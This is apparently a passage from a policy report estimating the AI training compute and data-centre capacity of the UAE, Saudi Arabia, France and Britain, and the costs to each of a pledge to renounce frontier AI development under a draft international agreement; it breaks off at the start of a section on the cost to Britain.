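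The tenants of Saudi data centres are also mostly foreign. Besides the unnamed American customer, The American Bazaar lists plans for a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI and 100 megawatts for Luma AI, an American developer of video-generating models. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, has a preliminary deal for up to half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

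### Falcon, K2 Think and Humain's Arabic models

Both countries have trained open-weight language models, and developers have published enough about some of them to estimate the compute. For an ordinary language model the usual approximation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token need less.

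The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released the same year, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times as much. The institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud, so even the country's best-known model relied on an American company's hardware. The Falcon models released in 2024 and 2025 have fewer parameters.

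K2 Think comes from G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi. The first version, from September 2025, was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that did well on mathematics tests for its size. Its developers made it by further training Qwen2.5, a model Alibaba had trained in China. The second version, from January 2026, uses a 70-billion-parameter base model that the university itself trained on about 12 trillion tokens. That comes to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the largest total among these models.

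Saudi Arabia's main effort is ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that the government's data and AI authority began and Humain took over. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* describes an Arabic language model as one aim of the Saudi purchase of Nvidia chips. Humain released a version with 34 billion parameters in August 2025. If it was trained on 5 to 15 trillion tokens, a common range for models of that size, it required 1 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

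A frontier run in late 2026 is 200 to 600 times larger than the biggest of these. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, that puts the Gulf developers roughly four years behind in compute. They are probably closer in capability, because they can also use better algorithms and other developers' open-weight models. Still, nothing suggests that either country could lead frontier development, and the Chinese model on which the first K2 Think was built limited its capability.

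### The war of 2026

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of the site, which is near an air base that houses American troops.

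*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites six anonymous sources who said the UAE will probably replace the single campus with a network of data centres across the country. They said officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, with the most sensitive data stored inside mountains. The first phase of Stargate would go ahead on the original site with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that the work was progressing as planned but did not deny a redesign. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision or what the changes would cost.

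Dispersal would make the later phases somewhat less useful for training, since a large run works best when its chips share one fast network. Developers can link several sites, but they need expensive connections and lose some efficiency. Dispersal would affect serving users much less, because each site can answer requests on its own. If the redesign goes ahead, the UAE would give up less by renouncing large training runs than it would have with a single campus.

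Inspection would become harder. Outsiders get much of their knowledge of large data centres from satellite images of cooling equipment and construction, and the UAE would have a legitimate military reason to hide both. Inspectors would need access to more places, including some that hold military data. The MIRI draft depends on such access, which is a lot to ask of the UAE so soon after an Iranian video showed a map of its main data centre.

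### Renouncing only their own models

A full renunciation pledge would also bind foreign tenants, but a Gulf government that wanted to join while giving up little could offer a narrower promise covering only the models its own companies and institutes develop.

How much the pledge would restrict the two states depends on the limit. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, it would rule out any successor as large as Falcon 180B or the second K2 Think, and probably the larger ALLaM models. These programmes have staff and budgets, so the states would be giving something up, but the sums are modest. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,900 H100s for 90 days, and that many cost about $60 million to buy in 2025. Their owners could quickly rent them to someone else. At a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the pledge would not have stopped any of the models described above.

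The larger loss would be the option to do more later, which few governments could use as easily as the Emirati one. G42's fifth of the yearly quota is 100,000 chips, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents if they are all GB300s. Used together for 90 days, they could complete a training run more than 100 times the size of any Emirati developer's largest so far. It is less clear whether G42 has the researchers to make good use of such a run, and its cloud business also needs the chips to serve customers.

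A pledge covering only the two countries' own developers would have almost no effect on the frontier. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek don't build on Falcon or ALLaM, and foreign companies could keep training in Abu Dhabi at any scale. The Emirati pledge might also stop covering G42, the main company it would apply to, if G42 became an American company to keep its access to chips.

### Renouncing foreign training as well

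A pledge that also barred foreign companies from training above the limit would apply to the campuses. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE at $7.6 billion, more than a hundred times the price of the chips for the largest Emirati training run. It estimates $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt, while Reuters gives $30 billion.

Signing would not write off the whole sum, because the tenants could keep serving users, the use that best suits the location. But OpenAI planned the site for chips that can switch between serving and training, and it would presumably pay less for a site limited to serving, or rent less of it. If half of the completed gigawatt stood idle as a result, for example, about $19 billion of equipment would earn nothing. The MIRI draft's ban on running chips that inspectors cannot verify would add to the loss.

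A hosting ban would also deprive the UAE of part of what it bargained for in 2025, when it accepted a break with Chinese AI and promised to invest in the United States in exchange for a place in the American AI industry. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, now speaks of AI services as a possible Emirati export. Under a ban, the UAE would still be bound by its commitments, and the United States would have less reason to keep sending it chips.

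Saudi Arabia would pay much less if it signed today. Little of its 6 gigawatts has been built, the Vera Rubin contracts are not final, and the gigawatt of grid capacity could serve other industries. Its committed spending is probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars or the low billions. That figure would rise quickly if the projects proceed. At the density used in the table, a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI would hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has now. If the Saudi government expects to sign eventually, it would save money by signing before it builds.

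### Would the tenants train elsewhere?

They almost certainly would, as long as the United States allowed it. OpenAI has larger sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site by late 2028, two and a half times the figure for the full Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects 4.2 million at a site in Shackelford County, Texas. OpenAI already moves capacity between sites, as when it dropped a plan to expand its Abilene, Texas, site to 2.1 gigawatts and sent that capacity to other locations.

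Even if OpenAI could not replace the Emirati chips, the delay would be short. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its fleet has since grown as fast as the world's total, about 2.6-fold a year, it now has around 4.4 million. The first phase of Stargate UAE would be about 6 per cent of that, or three weeks of growth. By the same reasoning, losing the full gigawatt in early 2028 would set OpenAI back by two to three months. OpenAI's growth may well differ from the global rate, but it would have to be several times slower for the delay to reach a year.

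A Gulf pledge could have a larger effect if electricity, rather than chips, is the scarce input. When chips are scarce, those meant for the Gulf would simply go to Texas, but when electricity is scarce they may have nowhere to go, and the Gulf's power stations and grid connections would be hard to replace. Nexithon Technologies interprets the Saudi loans as a bet that the bottleneck will move from chips to grid connections. That may happen by 2028, but tenants could still look to other countries, and the American projects that Epoch AI tracks suggest that OpenAI expects to find several gigawatts in the United States.

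The Gulf states may have more influence as investors. In November 2026, regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The round is comparable in size to the cost of Stargate UAE, and the money can pay for training anywhere, so a pledge covering only Emirati territory would not affect it. A promise not to finance frontier development would go further, although the leading American developers have many other investors.

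The case for a hosting pledge is much stronger once the United States and China have both stopped. Their own government's ban would then restrain the American companies in Abu Dhabi, and the remaining danger would be someone else using the machines there. A completed Stargate UAE could train a model with 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than any training run is likely to have used by late 2026. If G42 owns the chips, an Emirati government outside the agreement could take over the site and offer it to a developer from a third country, or to researchers who had left the American companies. Washington could cut off new chips, software support and spare parts, but the existing machines might keep working long enough for one run.

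In that case the narrow promise would be of little use, since the UAE could keep it and still rent the whole site to an outsider. The broad promise would protect the agreement, and the UAE would give up less by making it than it would now, because the American tenants would already have stopped training there.

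## France

Unlike the Gulf states, France has a company that trains large general-purpose models from scratch on its own chips. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is a domestic lab, meaning an AI developer headquartered in the state with no foreign owner. In independent tests in October 2026, its newest model ranked highest among those from outside the United States and China (Downing 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). If any middle power's pledge would remove a serious developer, it is probably France's.

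### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The run took roughly two months, according to Franzen's (2026) *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

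Those figures are enough for an estimate of the run's size. At 2.5 H100s per chip, Mistral used about 9,500 H100-equivalents. With 35 per cent utilisation for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, that gives

9,500 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The true figure is probably between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic, which would raise the figure, but models that activate only some of their parameters often use chips less efficiently, which would lower it. The token-based formula suggests the lower end, because 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would mean training on 58 trillion tokens, more than developers of similar models have usually reported.

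Mistral's training run used about as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A frontier run in late 2026 is 60 to 180 times larger, and Colossus 2 could repeat Mistral's run in about eleven hours.

The gap in capability is smaller but still wide. The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind open-weight models from four Chinese companies. In late October the firm changed the index so that 60 per cent of the tests were private or had secret answers. *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article from the AI-written news service Le Fil IA, reports that Large 4 fell to 25 while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points each. The old index had probably overstated their ability, perhaps because their training data included public test questions.

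The finished model scored 26, ranking tenth of 23 in a comparison cited in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models. Large 4 scores well below the best Chinese models, so it must be more than 93 days behind.

Mistral does better in its chosen specialities. Large 4 roughly ties with the leading open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's coding index. However, in blind tests commissioned by Mistral, human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 per cent of comparisons. Large 4 also has the highest score of any model on a test of reproducing and patching software vulnerabilities. Maier points out that several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task, so the result partly measures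 whether a model will attempt it.

### Owners and money

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 8 September 2026). The round's investors therefore bought at most 14 per cent of the company between them.

Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names the investors but not their stakes. Samsung led the funding round, joined by existing shareholders including Nvidia, several American venture capital firms and the Dutch company ASML, which had bought about 11 per cent in 2025. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, and Luxembourg are also shareholders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, reports that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders. The French government and the Commission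 would thus be restricting a company they have just helped to finance.

In early 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said its annualised revenue was above $400 million and that he expected revenue of more than €1 billion for the year. Both the revenue and the €3 billion in new capital are small for this industry. The new capital is about half a per cent of what four American companies together planned to spend in 2026.

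### What runs and what is planned

The French state has modest computing capacity of its own. Jean Zay, a research supercomputer near Paris, gained 1,456 H100s in 2025. A training run using all of those chips full-time could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks, but many research projects share them. In 2022 an international group of researchers used an earlier version of the machine to train BLOOM, an open-weight model that took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A much larger public supercomputer, Alice Recoque, was ordered in November 2025 for a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris.

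Mistral chose the same town for its main data centre. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to fill the 44-megawatt site with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The training of Large 4 shows that at least 3,800 of Mistral's chips are working. Mistral has also announced a site in Sweden for 2027.

The private campuses are much larger, but nearly all of their capacity is still to come. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment commitments, mostly from foreign companies and funds. The Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion, partly for a data centre of up to one gigawatt at Cambrai. Mistral, Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX plan a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. In 2025 they expected to start building in late 2026 and to open the first part in 2028.

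Converting €109 billion into computing power is hard because some investors pay only for buildings and electrical equipment and leave tenants to buy the chips. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, which includes chips, the money would buy roughly 3 gigawatts of capacity. If none of it were spent on chips, it would buy several times as much.

The table compares these machines with one of the EU's planned "gigafactories" over the same 90-day run as before. The Fouju estimate assumes the same density as the full Stargate UAE site.

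| Site | Status | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, H100 section | running | 1,456 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Mistral, chips used for Large 4 | running | 9,500 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel when full | financed | 34,500 | 9 × 10^25 |
| One EU gigafactory | planned | 250,000 | 7 × 10^26 |
| Fouju, full 1.4 GW | planned | 2.8 million | 8 × 10^27 |

### The forecast for 2031

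The most detailed projection of French capacity is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI. It projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. France would have 37 per cent of the 2031 total, or about 7.7 gigawatts, followed by Norway and Germany with 9 per cent each. Most European capacity today is in the Nordic countries.

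The forecast uses a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It assumes that developers will complete most of what they have announced and that European policy will be no more ambitious than it is now. The forecasters acknowledge that some projects may never be built and that they may have missed others. The risk of unbuilt projects seems more serious for France, because its total depends on a few very large sites. If Fouju alone were not built, the French figure would drop by about 18 per cent.

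Even if everything goes to plan, France's share of the world total would be small. Europe 2031 assumes that bottlenecks in chipmaking will slow global growth from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, but still projects about 370 gigawatts worldwide. France would have 2 per cent of that. Europe as a whole would have slightly more than 5 per cent, about the same as now, after a brief rise to 8 per cent in 2028.

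Europe 2031 calls the leading countries "compute owners", but the database counts data centres by location. Foreign companies could own or rent much of France's 7.7 gigawatts, as they do in the Gulf, and Mistral's share could be quite small. A French pledge would bind those foreign companies on French soil.

### The European layer

France does not fully control even the public supercomputers on its territory. The European Union buys its largest supercomputers through EuroHPC, a body it runs jointly with participating countries. The EU pays up to half the cost of each machine and receives a matching share of its computing time, which EuroHPC awards to users from across Europe. Alice Recoque, in France, is one of these machines. France could ban large training runs on it, but would be restricting a resource that other governments and the EU helped pay for.

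A French ban would not apply to the shared machines in other countries. JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and could complete a training run of more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, several times the size of the run for Large 4. French companies can apply for time on it. Under the nationality principle, France could forbid its own companies to train large models there, but it could not stop a German company from hiring their researchers.

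The gigafactories would widen this gap. The European Commission announced them at the Paris summit, with €20 billion in funding for four or five sites of around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If those chips match the GB300, one site would have almost as much computing power as the first phase of Stargate UAE. It would still be too small for a frontier training run in late 2026, but a training run there could be 40 times the size of Mistral's largest so far. Companies would operate the sites with private, national and EU money, and customers from any member state could use them.

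France may not be free to sign a pledge alone. Under the EU treaties, only the Union can make international agreements that could affect its common rules, and the EU's AI Act already regulates general-purpose models, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Governments keep responsibility for national security, so France could argue that a pledge falls outside the rule. But when the Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in 2024, the Commission signed for the whole EU. A joint European pledge would be legally safer, and more useful because it would also cover Jülich and the gigafactories.

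### What France would lose

The effect on Mistral depends on the limit. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it could not train another model close to the size of Large 4, and the draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would prevent it from improving the one it has. Mistral spent about three weeks on more reinforcement learning between the preview and the final release. If this work used a tenth of the chips at a third of the normal efficiency, it would still have taken about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

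A training limit of 10^25 FLOP would hold Mistral at or slightly below its present scale. A limit of 10^26 would not stop anything it does today, since a 90-day run of that size would need slightly more than all the chips planned for Bruyères-le-Châtel. But Mistral has just raised €3 billion, partly to expand its training capacity, so the 10^26 limit would probably start to restrict it within a year or two. The chips alone for a 10^27 run would cost about $12 billion, more than three times what Mistral raised, so a pledge at that level would not restrict its own work.

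Besides the financial loss, renunciation would set back France's policy aim of technological independence. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Europe 2031 similarly argues that foreign companies and states will hesitate to cut off a continent with substantial computing power of its own. A pledge that ended Mistral's large training runs would cap the capabilities of the only widely used European alternative to American and Chinese models.

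Europeans who mainly want control of their data and systems have substitutes. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of a Chinese model. Maier's example of a customer that values such control, the mathematics platform Open Math OS, runs Large 4 alongside several Chinese models. But some governments and companies will not use Chinese models for sensitive work and would have to rely on American ones. Customers can run at least one American model themselves, Amazon's open-weight Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier.

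By joining a worldwide freeze, France would also be agreeing to stay behind the United States. The existing American models, which would stay on sale, were trained with perhaps a hundred times as much compute as Mistral's. But without a freeze, the gap might widen, because Mistral's rivals are heavily outspending it. In that case, a pledge would preserve a position that Mistral could otherwise lose. French officials would have to judge whether Mistral is more likely to catch up or fall further behind without a freeze.

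### The value of deployment

Much of Mistral's business would continue under a pledge to renounce frontier AI. It adapts models to a customer's data, installs them on the customer's machines and rents out computing power. It counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC. They are paying largely for control, and many of their tasks do not require the world's best model.

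Adapting a model takes little compute. Training Large 4 further on a billion tokens of a company's documents would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Even the MIRI draft requires no permission below 10^22 FLOP, which would be enough for about 34 billion tokens. The chip rules would cause more trouble. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of Large 4 fills the memory of about 14 H100s, so a customer that ran two copies on H100s would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and have to admit inspectors. Customers who bought Large 4 to keep outsiders away from their data might object.

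A high limit avoids these problems as long as it comes without the cluster rule. With a limit of 10^27, Mistral could continue its training and services for years. France would give up little by signing, because the terms would do little to restrain Mistral.

The argument from deployment also has a weakness at low limits. Mistral describes frontier research as the foundation of its infrastructure and products, and customers expect regular improvements. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the cost of running Large 4 its biggest defect. If Mistral could not train a cheaper successor, it could reduce that cost only by running the model more efficiently. If developers elsewhere were still free to train, Mistral's customers could switch to those developers' models. Mistral's service business would therefore be much safer under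 a pledge that everyone signed than under one that bound France alone.

### Mistral after an American and Chinese halt

A French pledge today would have very little effect on the frontier. The leading developers do not depend on Mistral's models, and better open-weight models are available from China. A ban on hosting would mostly send chips to other countries, as a similar ban in the Gulf would. Europe 2031 likewise assumes that where data centres are built does not change how many chips factories make.

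If the United States and China stop, Mistral would be one of the developers closest to the frontier that are still free to train. It has a science team of about 300 people with experience of large training runs, which the Gulf companies mostly lack. Scher and colleagues guess that a developer could catch up within a couple of years, and Mistral's hardware makes that plausible.

With the 34,500 H100-equivalents planned for Bruyères-le-Châtel, Mistral would need more than two and a half years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the low estimate for today's frontier. But if better algorithms keep cutting the compute required by a factor of three each year, in two years Mistral could match such a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which the same chips could deliver in about three and a half months. To match a frontier model trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, it would have to wait three years, but it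 would still not need the campus at Fouju or any new chips.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow once the leading companies stopped, since they do much of the research, so these dates are early estimates. Washington could also make it hard for Mistral to replace failed chips. Neither obstacle looks large enough to rule out France catching up within five years, and an American or Chinese government would want France's signature before halting.

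## The United Kingdom

Britain has frontier AI researchers, but they work for foreign companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and develops Gemini, one of the strongest families of AI models, but it belongs to Google's American parent, Alphabet. A British government could stop DeepMind's frontier work in London, but Google would then decide whether to continue it in California.

### Google DeepMind in London

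Three researchers founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its Californian laboratory, to form the division that now makes Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that union recognition, if won, would cover around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, and CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* gives a slightly higher figure. These figures are a rough guide to the size of the London workforce, and they include people who work on science or safety rather than on Gemini. Google DeepMind has several thousand employees worldwide, so a substantial minority of them probably work in London.

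DeepMind, the British subsidiary, would be hard to separate from Google. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists revenue of £1,325 million, all from research for other Alphabet companies. Those companies also employ its entire workforce, and Google guarantees its finances. The revenue does not reliably show how much Gemini depends on London, because it is an internal payment within Alphabet.

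DeepMind's accounts help to show where training happens. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 840 kilowatts. Even if all of that had powered chips, it would have run only about 600 H100s, whereas a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs 370,000. The energy figure covers only sites that DeepMind controls, so it leaves out Google's data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London. Google trains Gemini across several data centres and does not disclose which ones, but its largest known sites are in the United States. Researchers in London can design experiments and start training runs at those sites remotely.

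Control of Gemini has also moved to California. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had recently moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, took over daily operations and Gemini. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that the head of an important AI coding project also moved from London to Mountain View.

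Google denies that power is shifting. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London and the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Three DeepMind engineers disagreed, and one described the change as a small step in a gradual trend. The appointments support the engineers' account of who runs Gemini, but they don't show that most of the London researchers have left or stopped contributing to the model.

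### Other developers

Other American developers employ researchers in London. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, mostly in salaries and share awards. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft also have AI teams in the city.

Britain has no domestic lab comparable to Mistral. *Nscale and ElevenLabs power £41bn AI boom as Britain cements unicorn crown* (Koopman, 2026) names two of the most valuable British AI start-ups, but Nscale builds data centres and ElevenLabs makes voice models.

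The most likely exception is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. It has raised $1.1 billion to develop systems that learn mainly by trial and error instead of from human text. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 35,000 H100s, enough for a training run of almost 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The company also has to pay staff and running costs, so its real limit is lower. A pledge to stay below 10^24 FLOP could end its research before anyone knows whether the approach works.

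### Computing in late 2026

The UK's largest public AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each as fast as an H100. It could repeat the training of Mistral Large 4 in about three and a half months if it did nothing else, but many research projects share it. The government plans to have twenty times as much public AI compute by 2030, or about 110,000 H100-equivalents, spread over several sites.

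Private companies promised much more in September 2025, when President Trump visited Britain. Nvidia said its partners would install up to 120,000 of its newest chips in the country by the end of 2026. The two best-known projects have since stalled.

Stargate UK was a data center project planned by OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said only that the company would "explore" using up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, blaming electricity prices and British copyright rules, and gave no restart date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) adds that OpenAI was cutting ambitious spending plans before a stock market listing. In July, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026)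 reported that OpenAI had apparently announced the project without visiting one of its main sites.

Nscale was also building a £2 billion data centre at Loughton, in Essex, with Microsoft as the main tenant. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 after the expected date for grid power slipped to the 2030s, though Nscale says it remains committed to the site. The site was planned to hold 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse*. Losing Microsoft may also make it harder for Nscale to raise money, and *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) suggests that the company's planned stock market listing is now in doubt.

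The table uses the same 90-day run as before and assumes that the Stargate UK chips would also have been GB300s.

| Site | Status | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | running | 5,448 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Stargate UK, first stage | paused | 20,000 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Loughton | no grid power until the 2030s | 57,600 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Stargate UK, possible expansion | paused | 77,500 | 2 × 10^26 |

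Even the largest of these would have been too small for a frontier run in late 2026. Some private capacity is operating. Nebius, for example, opened a site in Surrey in late 2025 designed for 4,000 Nvidia chips, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The government is trying to attract larger projects through AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get help with planning permission and grid connections. By early 2026 it had named zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north and south Wales, and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* notes that the pause affects the north-eastern zone, around North Tyneside and Blyth. Companies that build in a zone still have to buy the chips. A pledge that forbade large training runs in the zones would mostly restrict plans without firm funding.

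### Sovereign AI and the AI Security Institute

British policy does not aim at a national frontier model. In 2025 the government set aside up to £500 million (roughly $660 million) for a Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British companies and gives researchers access to data and computing power. The full amount is about 60 per cent of what Ineffable Intelligence has raised. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for Britain. It describes a policy that combines public computers, private ones in Britain and computing power abroad.

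An American order in June 2026 showed the risk of relying on foreign models. Washington told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?*, the University of Surrey paper that describes the order, counts only the United States and China as producers of frontier AI and treats every other country as dependent to some degree. It is right to count Britain as dependent despite DeepMind's presence there, because a similar order to Google could in principle cut off British users of Gemini and even the British staff who help to build it.

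The AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 can hack. One test used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The American models ran with some safeguards switched off so that testers could measure their full ability.

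A pledge need not stop the institute's testing, because testing runs a finished model instead of training a new one, but the terms could still hinder the work. Under the MIRI draft, the institute would need approval for any training experiment above 10^22 FLOP, and Isambard-AI, the supercomputer it uses, would be subject to inspection. An exemption for government safety testing would solve most of the problem.

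Access to American models is less secure because the institute relies on developers' cooperation. If Britain alone banned frontier development, these companies might cooperate less, although they would still gain from expert testing and good relations with a large market. If many countries signed, the institute's staff would be well suited to checking whether others complied.

### What a pledge would stop

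A pledge that banned only large training runs on British soil would have little effect on DeepMind, because its researchers in London could keep writing code for machines in the United States. Britain would appear to have renounced frontier AI, but its main contribution, the work of these researchers, would continue.

A full renunciation pledge, like the MIRI draft, would also cover the people doing the work. Britain would then have to stop DeepMind's London staff from working on new Gemini models above the limit, and the same would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic researchers in London. DeepMind could continue its work on protein structures, weather forecasting and other specialised systems if the pledge allowed it.

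Enforcement would require distinguishing frontier research from other work. A researcher who finds a better way to train small models may improve the next Gemini without starting a large training run. The government could ask companies to keep separate teams and records, but inspectors would have to understand the research well to spot a breach.

### Would the work move to California?

Much of it could move quickly. The models, the chips and Gemini's leadership are already in the United States, where many of Google's researchers know the same code. The United States caps new visas in its main skilled-worker category, but companies can use another visa, which has no annual cap, to transfer specialists and managers who have worked for them abroad for at least a year. Google could also send people to its other research offices, such as Zurich, if Switzerland had not signed.

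AI researchers already change employers often, and sometimes countries. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans were among several prominent London researchers who joined Anthropic. Their moves suggest that people will leave DeepMind for better prospects, although changing employer is easier than moving a family to another continent. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain reportedly bar staff from joining a competitor for up to a year, but such a clause would not affect a transfer within Google.

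There is also evidence that Google would lose something. Much of the skill of training large models is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down, so even many new recruits might not replace someone who knows why earlier training runs failed. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) finds that companies place extraordinary value on the few people who can direct this research. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his start-up's team.

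Some London staff would refuse to move to California. Many have homes and families in Britain, and moving would not resolve the objections to Google's military contracts that led to the union campaign. Those who stayed could start companies, join universities or work on AI that the pledge allowed. Britain would keep some of the talent even if Google kept most of the Gemini work.

Google researchers in London and Mountain View have worked on Gemini together since 2023, so neither office holds all the knowledge. But people familiar with the arrangement told Bloomberg that the distance complicated decisions and frustrated staff, and Google began moving leaders to California without any pledge. A ban would speed up that move and might reduce some of the problems caused by distance.

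A rough calculation shows how long a delay might last. Suppose London does 30 per cent of the research behind Gemini, half of the London researchers refuse to move, and Google replaces them steadily over a year. Google would start with 15 per cent less research effort and lose an average of 7.5 per cent over the year, or just under one month of work. If every London researcher left Google and replacing them took two years, the loss would be about three and a half months.

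The estimate relies on a guess of 30 per cent and on the assumption that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. The delay would be longer if a few people in London were irreplaceable, and shorter if Google were limited mainly by a shortage of chips. The departures of 2026 are a partial test. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June target and was still unreleased in August, but DeepMind engineers blamed a failure to prioritise coding that began the previous summer. Google had already started training Gemini 4 and released it in the autumn. It therefore lost several senior people without falling out of the leading group, though losing a whole office would be a harder test.

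### The cost to Britain

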